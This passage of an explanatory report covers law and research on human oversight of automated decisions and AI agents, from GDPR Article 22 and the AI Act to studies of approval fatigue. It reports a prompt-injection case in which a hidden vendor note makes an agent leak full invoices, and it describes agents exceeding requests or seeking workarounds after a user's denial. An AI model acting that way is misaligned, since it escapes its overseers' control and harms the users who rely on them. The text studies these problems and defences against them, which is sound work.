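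These remedies work well against a steel supplier with an office and a bank account, but they are much weaker against an anonymous recipient, who can ignore the order. The claimant must then find someone else who controls the code. In February 2023 the English High Court ordered Oasis, a company that ran a service on Ethereum, to help retrieve cryptocurrency stolen a year earlier from a payment system called Wormhole. The thief had deposited the money in contracts that Oasis's key-holders could upgrade. The key-holders used a previously unknown weakness in their own access system to remove about $225 million.

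The order returned stolen property, but it also showed that Oasis could move its customers' deposits without their consent. Anyone who holds an upgrade key can receive such an order from a court in any country where they live or do business. A company can avoid this by giving up the key, but then it can't help its own customers.

It is unclear whether courts can require programmers to create such a power. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), the owner of some inaccessible bitcoin argued that Bitcoin's software developers owed it a duty to write code that would restore its access. The English Court of Appeal thought the argument serious enough for a trial, but the case ended before one took place.

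Arbitration can be quicker, and it can be linked directly to the code. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and technology specialists, published its Digital Dispute Resolution Rules in 2021. Parties can adopt them with a single sentence, which may be in the code itself. If the contract has an automatic process for resolving disputes, such as a panel whose vote the code carries out, the result is legally binding. Any other dispute goes to arbitrators, who try to decide within 30 days. The parties may stay anonymous to each other, but they must prove their identities to the arbitrators.

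The arbitrators may also operate, modify, sign or cancel a digital asset themselves with any key available to them, or order a party to do so. The rules authorize them to act directly, but they can do so only if the contract is designed to allow it. If the manufacturer and supplier adopted the rules but never gave the arbitrator a key, she could order a refund but could not carry it out herself. The manufacturer would then have to ask a court to enforce her award, which is possible in more than 170 countries under a 1958 treaty.

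### Who should be able to intervene

Anyone who can stop or change an automated contract can misuse that power. The manufacturer might pause payments because it is short of cash, and the supplier might change the code to release money before delivery. The same problem exists without a blockchain. Quoine, the exchange in the Singapore case, could technically cancel its customer's trades but had no right to. Yet removing the power leaves both companies exposed to every coding error and false delivery report.

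The powers differ in how much damage they can do, so it makes sense to give them to different people. A short pause can delay a payment but cannot steal it, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask anyone. A single employee can reasonably hold that power. A refund or a change of code can move money permanently and should require more agreement. The steel contract might divide the powers as follows:

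| Power | Who can use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a payment | Either company | The pause ends after three working days unless the arbitrator extends it. |
| Release or refund disputed money | Both companies together, or one with the arbitrator | The code can pay only the two companies. |
| Change the code | Both companies together | The change takes effect after ten days and does not affect orders already accepted. |
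| Replace the arbitrator | Both companies together, or an outside body if she is unavailable | She finishes any dispute she has begun, unless she is unable to. |

This would not stop a manufacturer from routinely pausing every payment for three days. The supplier could ask for interest on any payment paused without good reason, and the arbitrator would decide what counts as a good reason. At 10% a year, three days' interest on €16,000 is about €13, which would hardly deter a company that needs cash. A fixed charge of €200 would work better, though a nervous employee might then let a doubtful payment through. The companies could waive the charge for the first few pauses each year.

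The pause's expiry also creates a risk for the manufacturer. If the buyer pauses a payment and then falls ill, the money goes out on the fourth day unless a colleague takes over. Keeping the money frozen would protect the manufacturer but leave the supplier waiting indefinitely. A fair compromise is to send the dispute to the arbitrator automatically when the pause expires, if the buyer has recorded a specific reason, such as a failed test of the steel.

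The purchasing agent should not hold any of these keys. If it did, an agent told to keep the factory supplied could lift a pause because the pause was delaying a delivery. The employee who holds the manufacturer's key should keep it on a separate device that shows her the payment without relying on the agent, as the trusted surface in AP2 does.

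## The right to a human decision

A manufacturer and its supplier can agree on spending caps and pause functions before they trade. A loan applicant has no such bargaining power with a bank, and a wrong refusal usually costs the bank too little to make a review worthwhile. Legislators have tried to protect her by giving her rights, such as the right to have a person reconsider the refusal, and by placing duties on the companies that build and use the system, such as the duty to have a competent employee oversee it. A right helps her only if she knows about it and uses it. A duty also protects people who never complain, but a company may neglect it for years before anyone notices.

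EU law uses both techniques. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, contains the right, and the AI Act of 2024 sets out the duties, mainly in Articles 14 and 26.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

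A decision is not solely automated if a person takes a meaningful part in it. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee routinely apply the system's result. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, after Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

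A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention as examples of similarly significant effects. Choosing which advert to show someone usually has no such effect. Article 22 protects only human beings. If a steel supplier's system refuses to sell to a manufacturing company on credit, the company has no right under it, though a self-employed welder might.

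A company may still make a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

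A bank that qualifies for an exception to Article 22 can refuse an applicant automatically and involve a person only if she objects. In practice, the article often gives her a right to a human decision only after an automated one. It also sets no minimum standard for the human review. An employee could check only that the software ran properly, even if the applicant disputes a missed payment and needs someone to look at her bank statements.

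### Scores and explanations

Credit scoring often involves two companies, and each can claim that the other made the decision. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her about her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

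In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender did not have the information to explain the score and the agency, which did, would not have had to explain it. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person has not invoked it.

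The *SCHUFA* judgment makes it harder for a bank to rely on a nominal human reviewer. If a loan officer reviews 300 scores a day and departs from only one, the score probably still counts as the decision. If she departs from 40, the bank has a better argument that she is making the decisions. The court set no percentage, so banks between these two cases cannot be sure whether their decisions count as automated.

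Under the judgment, the applicant can seek human intervention from the credit agency, but the agency's employee can only correct the score. She then has to persuade the bank to look at her application again.

A person also needs to know what led to a decision in order to contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's right of access entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

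A lender might explain, for instance, that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had not missed a payment in March. If she paid on time and kept the receipt, she can contest that claim. The explanation helps her less if she did miss the payment but thinks the model gives it too much weight.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that would also delete the Data Act's rules on smart contracts. The new text would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule allowing companies to make them in the same three cases. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

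The Commission presents the addition as a matter of legal certainty, and it does address a real problem. A person could make almost any decision that a bank automates, so if that alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing. Opponents can reply that a bank should at least have to show that automation does something its staff could not reasonably do, such as handling a very large number of applications. Otherwise, the bank could call automation necessary merely because it is cheaper.

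Replacing the right with a permission would change less at first, because the list of exceptions would stay the same. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and in *SCHUFA* the Court of Justice relied on Article 22 being a prohibition. If the law instead listed permitted uses, judges would have less reason to interpret doubtful cases in the applicant's favour.

The Council of the EU moved away from this part of the proposal early on. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the first Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, and welcomed this. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, also uses the language of a right and includes the safeguards of human intervention and contestation. However, its preamble keeps the Commission's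 point that a company may automate a decision about a contract even though a human could take it.

A preamble guides judges but cannot override the articles. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects to the Council's general habit of cutting the articles and expanding the preamble, because it leaves more for regulators to interpret. For Article 22, regulators would have to decide how strictly the word "necessary" still limits automated decisions.

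The Council agreed its final mandate on 21 October. The late changes described in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) concern trade secrets and the burden on small companies, and White's summary mentions no change to automated decisions. The Council therefore probably kept the June approach, although neither account confirms the final wording of Article 22. The current article remains in force either way.

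### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or place them on the market, and deployers, the companies that use them in their own work. A software company that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and the bank that uses it is a deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system and its risks, the overseer must be able to:

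- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The provider thus supplies a way to override the score, and the bank assigns an employee who knows when to use it and is allowed to.

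Together the two articles cover knowledge, authority and power, three of the four conditions for meaningful control. They omit the fourth, time, though a regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee credit decisions at 96 seconds a file. They also do not generally require anyone to look at each decision, so a bank could have a small team check samples and halt the system if refusals suddenly rise. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

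Neither article gives a refused applicant the right to speak to the overseer. Article 86 does entitle people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Banks do not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of regulated products.

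Under the same regulation, providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They only have to take measures to support such knowledge. Article 26 separately requires training for overseers, so the weaker general duty matters more for other employees, such as the branch staff who explain a refusal to a customer.

### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in an annex. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The list is narrower than it may sound:

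| Use of the system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's credit | Yes | The annex lists it, except for detecting fraud. |
| Sorting job applications, or deciding on promotion or dismissal | Yes | The annex lists both. |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes | The annex lists both. |
| Rejecting a claim on home insurance | Generally no | The insurance entry covers only life and health insurance. |
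| Helping a judge to interpret facts and apply the law | Yes | The annex also covers similar uses in arbitration and other dispute resolution. |
| Reviewing contracts for a law firm's clients | Generally no | The firm is not deciding a dispute. |
| Buying steel from another company | Generally no | The annex does not list business purchasing. |

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, such as credit scoring systems.

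The manufacturer's purchasing agent therefore usually falls outside Articles 14 and 26. The articles could still apply if the agent evaluated the creditworthiness of a supplier who was a sole trader, because it would then be assessing a human being. If the manufacturer and its supplier replaced the arbitrator in their smart contract with an AI model, that model might also be a high-risk system.

Leaving out ordinary purchasing is reasonable, because the manufacturer mainly risks its own money and can negotiate safeguards with its suppliers. Leaving out home insurance claims is harder to defend, because a family whose house has burned down may lose more from a wrong rejection than an applicant loses from being refused a small loan. The family may have rights under Article 22, but it would have to know about them while it had nowhere to live.

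### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, it has let companies make solely automated decisions for a wider range of reasons, unless the decisions use sensitive data. But companies must tell people about significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

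Under the British law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. In judging this, a company must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The act does not specify what else makes involvement meaningful, but it lets the government settle particular cases by regulation. This power allows the law to keep up with technology, but a government could also use it to decide that fairly superficial reviews are enough.

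California's privacy regulator has written a more precise definition. Its rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in fields such as lending, housing, health care and employment. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
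- analyse that output together with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A clerk who sees only a score fails the second requirement, even if she is allowed to reject the score. If no one meets all three requirements, the business must give notice and explain its use of the system on request. It must also let people opt out, with several exceptions, including when it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

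Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and covers systems that materially influence important decisions, including those on loans, jobs and housing. After an adverse decision, a person can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, but the company only has to provide the review as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and may not simply default to the system's output.

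These laws differ in how they treat companies that add a human reviewer. Under the GDPR, the British act and California's rules, a decision is exempt from the special rules if a reviewer takes a meaningful part in it. This encourages companies to involve people earlier, but it can leave applicants worse off if the reviewer makes a mistake, because they lose the right to a second look. Colorado's test avoids this because it also covers decisions that a person makes, if a score influenced them. But its phrase "commercially reasonable" gives companies an excuse that the EU and Britain do not offer.

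### Reaching a human being

People also want to reach a person when a chatbot cannot help them, even if no one has made a decision about them. Since June 2026, EU rules on selling financial services at a distance have let consumers ask for a person when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. They can ask before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

A Spanish customer service law of December 2025 went further, requiring large companies and providers of basic services such as electricity to let customers speak to a person on request. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act*, would make companies tell callers when they are dealing with AI and transfer them on request to a human agent in the country.

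These rules could have helped Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed about bereavement fares. An employee might have told him the correct rule before he bought his ticket. But a right to human contact does not guarantee that the employee can fix the problem. The right would be more useful if the employee had to fix the problem or pass it to a colleague who could within a fixed time.

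### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a €10,000 loan. Her records wrongly show a missed payment, which lowers her credit score to 580. The bank requires 600, and its system refuses her within seconds.

In the EU, the bank would probably argue that the automated decision was necessary for the loan contract. She could then obtain human intervention under Article 22 and show her receipt. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, gives her a further right. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, she can ask for an explanation, give her point of view and have the bank review both the assessment and the decision. This right applies even if the decision is not solely automated, so the bank cannot avoid it by adding a loan officer.

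In Britain she could also contest the refusal and have a person intervene. In California the new rules would probably not help her, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law, including most data in a consumer loan application. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal, but not to a human review. In Colorado, from 2027, she could correct the record and request a review, unless one of the state law's exemptions applied to her lender.

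Her position changes if a loan officer has taken a real part in the decision:

| Law | If the system alone refuses her | If a loan officer takes a real part |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | She can obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. | She has no right under this article, unless the bank drew strongly on an automated score. |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | She can obtain an explanation and a review. | She has the same right. |
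| UK act of 2025 | She can obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. | She has no right under these rules. |
| California's rules | They probably exempt her loan data. | They probably exempt her loan data. |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | She can correct her data and request a review. | She has the same right if the system materially influenced the decision. |

From December 2027, the AI Act could help other applicants too. Someone overseeing the bank's scoring system might notice that one data supplier often wrongly reports missed payments. The bank could then correct the scores of people who never questioned their refusals.

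None of these laws entitles her to the loan. If the reviewer deletes the false entry and her score rises above 600, she will probably get the loan. If she did miss the payment, the reviewer may confirm the refusal.

### Arguments for and against the right

Supporters often appeal to dignity, arguing that a bank should consider a loan applicant as an individual and not just as a member of a statistical group. Critics can answer that a loan officer who applies a fixed cut-off treats her no more individually than a computer does, and that she may care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it. The argument from dignity is therefore stronger when the reviewer listens to her reasons and responds to them than when the reviewer only repeats the calculation.

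In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the law should give people a way to contest decisions as well as transparency, because knowing about a mistake does not correct it. A challenge can also reveal errors that affect others. If 40 applicants dispute entries from the same data supplier, the bank has good reason to investigate the supplier.

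But the reviewer may not need to be human. A current AI model can read the applicant's letter and receipt and recommend a different result, perhaps more carefully than a tired employee would. This could allow many more people to have their cases reviewed. However, the reviewing model may share the first system's faults, particularly if both rely on the same records. The applicant may also want a person who can be held responsible for the answer.

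The most practical reason for the right to a human decision is that automated systems can misjudge unusual cases. A scoring model may give a doctor who has just moved from Brazil the same score as someone who has never repaid a debt, because she has no local credit history. A loan officer can ask for her Brazilian bank statements and her employment contract. The bank could program its system to refer such cases to an employee automatically, but a right to review also covers cases the bank did not anticipate.

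The usual objections, cost and delay, apply mainly to proposals that would have a person make every decision. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 30,000. At €15 a review, having a person review every application would cost €1.5 million. If only 5% of refused applicants request a review, the cost falls to €22,500, and only those 1,500 people wait longer for a final answer.

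The cost is low only because most people don't use the right. The other 28,500 refused applicants get no review, and those who ask may be the most confident or best informed rather than those with the strongest cases. The bank could partly correct for this by reviewing a random sample of refusals. At the same price per review, 1,000 reviews would cost €15,000 and could reveal a fault affecting thousands of people.

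Human inconsistency is a more serious objection. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. The typical difference between two underwriters was 55% of their average price, while executives had expected about 10%. Two loan officers might likewise reach opposite results on the same appeal, so an applicant's chances would depend on who read her file.

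A company can reduce this variation by requiring written reasons and having a second officer check some of the decisions. It can also forbid reviewers to make the applicant's position worse, so that asking for a review carries no risk. This rule protects people who ask, but it doesn't make the reviews fair to others with equally good applications. Whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce is an empirical question.

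In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people generally need such a right and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the borrowers it gives a 10% chance of default do default. Huq's proposal would help many people who would never appeal. But a model can be well calibrated across thousands of applicants and still give one of them the wrong score because her file contains somebody else's missed payment.

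## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

A requirement for human review assumes that the reviewer will notice and correct the system's errors. She has to detect the errors, be willing to override the system, and leave its correct results alone. A loan officer can fail at each of these. She may overlook a false entry that led the system to refuse a loan, or notice it but let the refusal stand because her manager dislikes exceptions. She may also correct that refusal but then overturn the system's correct refusals of three applicants who cannot repay.

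### The early evidence

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others required an official to keep discretion over the final decision, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that people could not reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies required.

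His examples include reviewers who trusted the system too much and reviewers who overrode it badly. London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system believed them about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges frequently departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's output did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. In a more encouraging example, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes.

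Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and then get public approval. He argued that if an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

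Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In one set of tasks, people identified fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people using the AI were right 69% of the time, four points below the AI alone. When the task was to identify birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and people using the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

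Newer studies have not overturned this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no overall loss, which might have meant that the problem was fading. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again in an almost entirely new set of studies, all on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it provides little evidence about the newest models.

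### Detecting the error

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure detection, because the researcher knows what the reviewer should have found. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They were better at noticing something the AI had wrongly reported (51%) than something it had missed (40%).

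The closest evidence for the case of a steel buyer who approves an agent's actions is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. A malicious instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

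Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in procurement, email and document tasks. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
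| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With an ordinary approval prompt, reviewers let through more than half of the unsafe requests. Giving them more information helped considerably. Rearranging that information may have helped further, but with 20 people per display, that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers let through almost a quarter. They could miss a larger share in practice, because a buyer who sees one bad order in 200 has less reason to stay suspicious than a study volunteer who sees one in two.

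### Overriding, and overriding well

Professionals often disregard a system's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Members of the public first did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these participants, and earned more if they chose well.

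Some professionals decided alone, some had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from one that used both. The last system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very readily. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

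Even this weak influence changed who got the job or loan. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those with the discriminatory system favoured men. The fair system removed the gender preference but left a preference for Germans, because the professionals overrode its advice partly to suit their own tastes. The reviewers therefore let through some of the machine's discrimination and added some of their own.

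Follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants help explain when people act on their doubts. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they might repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests because of fatigue or a deadline, without trusting the agent any more than before.

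In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on how judges use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no score. Across the literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found at most modest effects and no sign of over-reliance. In one study, the scores' influence declined over time.

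Some judges are much better than others at overriding an algorithm, a difference that an average across all judges would hide. A study of 62 judges found a group who outperformed the algorithm, apparently by making good use of details it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little about their conduct.

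### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible because the reviewers had different amounts of information. A judge has heard lawyers argue and has her own view of the defendant before a score can sway her. A police officer comparing a stranger's face with a computer's match has little other information. The volunteers with the shortest approval prompt had even less, because it left out the facts they needed.

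Stakes also matter. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may print her name, which probably explains some of the overrides towards detention. Participants in the hiring experiment risked a few euros, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers risked nothing. Laboratory reviewers may therefore be less careful than real ones, but they may also be more careful, because they know they are being studied and work for 20 minutes instead of a year.

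The studies also measure different outcomes. The court trial measured whether scores changed the judges' error rates. A judge whose decisions match the scores 70% of the time may have made the same decisions without them. The hiring experiment measured which groups benefited, and a small effect on each choice adds up over many choices. A system can have little effect on accuracy and still shift decisions against women.

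A loan officer who reads the whole file and meets the applicant works under conditions closer to the judge's. If she sees only a score and a button, the approval experiment is a better guide to how she will perform.

### Why agents are harder to review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make each part of the reviewer's job harder, and that doing the job weakens the abilities it requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Newer studies support several steps of the argument.

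An agent asks for permission far more often than a scoring system issues scores. This leads to approval fatigue, in which a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless actions stops reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do; some cases involved both. Since the study covers only reports of trouble, it does not show how often approval works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong.

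Reviewers can also miss errors in the long records that agents leave. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The participants found the step-by-step record repetitive and tiring, and missed small errors that changed the result.

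The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A buyer might likewise be reassured by a record showing that a purchasing agent compared six mills, checked their certificates and negotiated a discount, even if the agent had misread the thickness of the plate.

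Refusing an agent's request may not stop it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. Agents also look for another way to do something when a user denies a request. If a buyer rejects an order from an untested mill, the agent might buy the same mill's steel through a distributor, and she would have to recognise where the steel came from a second time.

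**Reviewers may also lose the skill they need.** In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of their work, but still have to handle the cases it cannot. A buyer who has negotiated for ten years may find an unusually low steel price suspicious, while someone who has only ever approved an agent's orders has not learned what a normal negotiation looks like.

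Mitchell and colleagues cite research on earlier automation, developers' accounts of feeling distant from code they must review, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. This evidence makes the danger plausible, but a company cannot use it to predict how quickly its buyers will get worse at catching errors. Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas an agent prompts them to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

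They also argue that tired reviewers could make errors harder for later reviewers to see. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim.

### Remedies and their limits

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers write down their own decision before they see the system's, because people who see a recommendation first tend to stay close to it. But reviewers may then stick to their own view whether or not it is right. The experts in *EduPanel* revised 17% of their own ratings when the AI's assessment was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error, so they barely distinguished between good and bad advice.

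Reviewers who decide each case before seeing the system's decision also duplicate its work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. A bank could ask reviewers to decide first only on difficult files.

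A company can plant errors to check whether a reviewer is paying attention, and respond to missed ones with a break or more training. It has to plant a fair number to estimate the catch rate well. If a buyer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, so a buyer who catches every order with an extra zero may still miss an unfavourable delivery clause.

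*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who receives five requests and reads each carefully with one who has reached her three-hundredth. Limiting the number of requests can reduce fatigue, but someone then has to decide which actions are risky enough to review. When several people labelled 125 agent actions for the paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any rule for selecting requests will therefore omit some that a sensible reviewer would have wanted to see.

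Breaks and rotation can keep reviewers alert, and regular practice can preserve their skill. For example, the manufacturer could have each buyer negotiate one order a week without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues propose such steps but do not measure their effects. Practice on ordinary orders may not prepare a buyer for a rare fraud.

A second system can read everything and flag suspicious cases for a person. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, without relying on the agent's own account. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions by itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. The monitor catches this kind of error much more reliably than a person with an approval prompt.

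Several checking systems together usually find more errors than one system alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information without introducing a false statement. He did not measure false alarms, so someone using all the systems might have had to read a great many.

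AI checkers also tend to raise the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped by 20.9%, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Adding a third AI checker to two others may therefore contribute less than adding a person.

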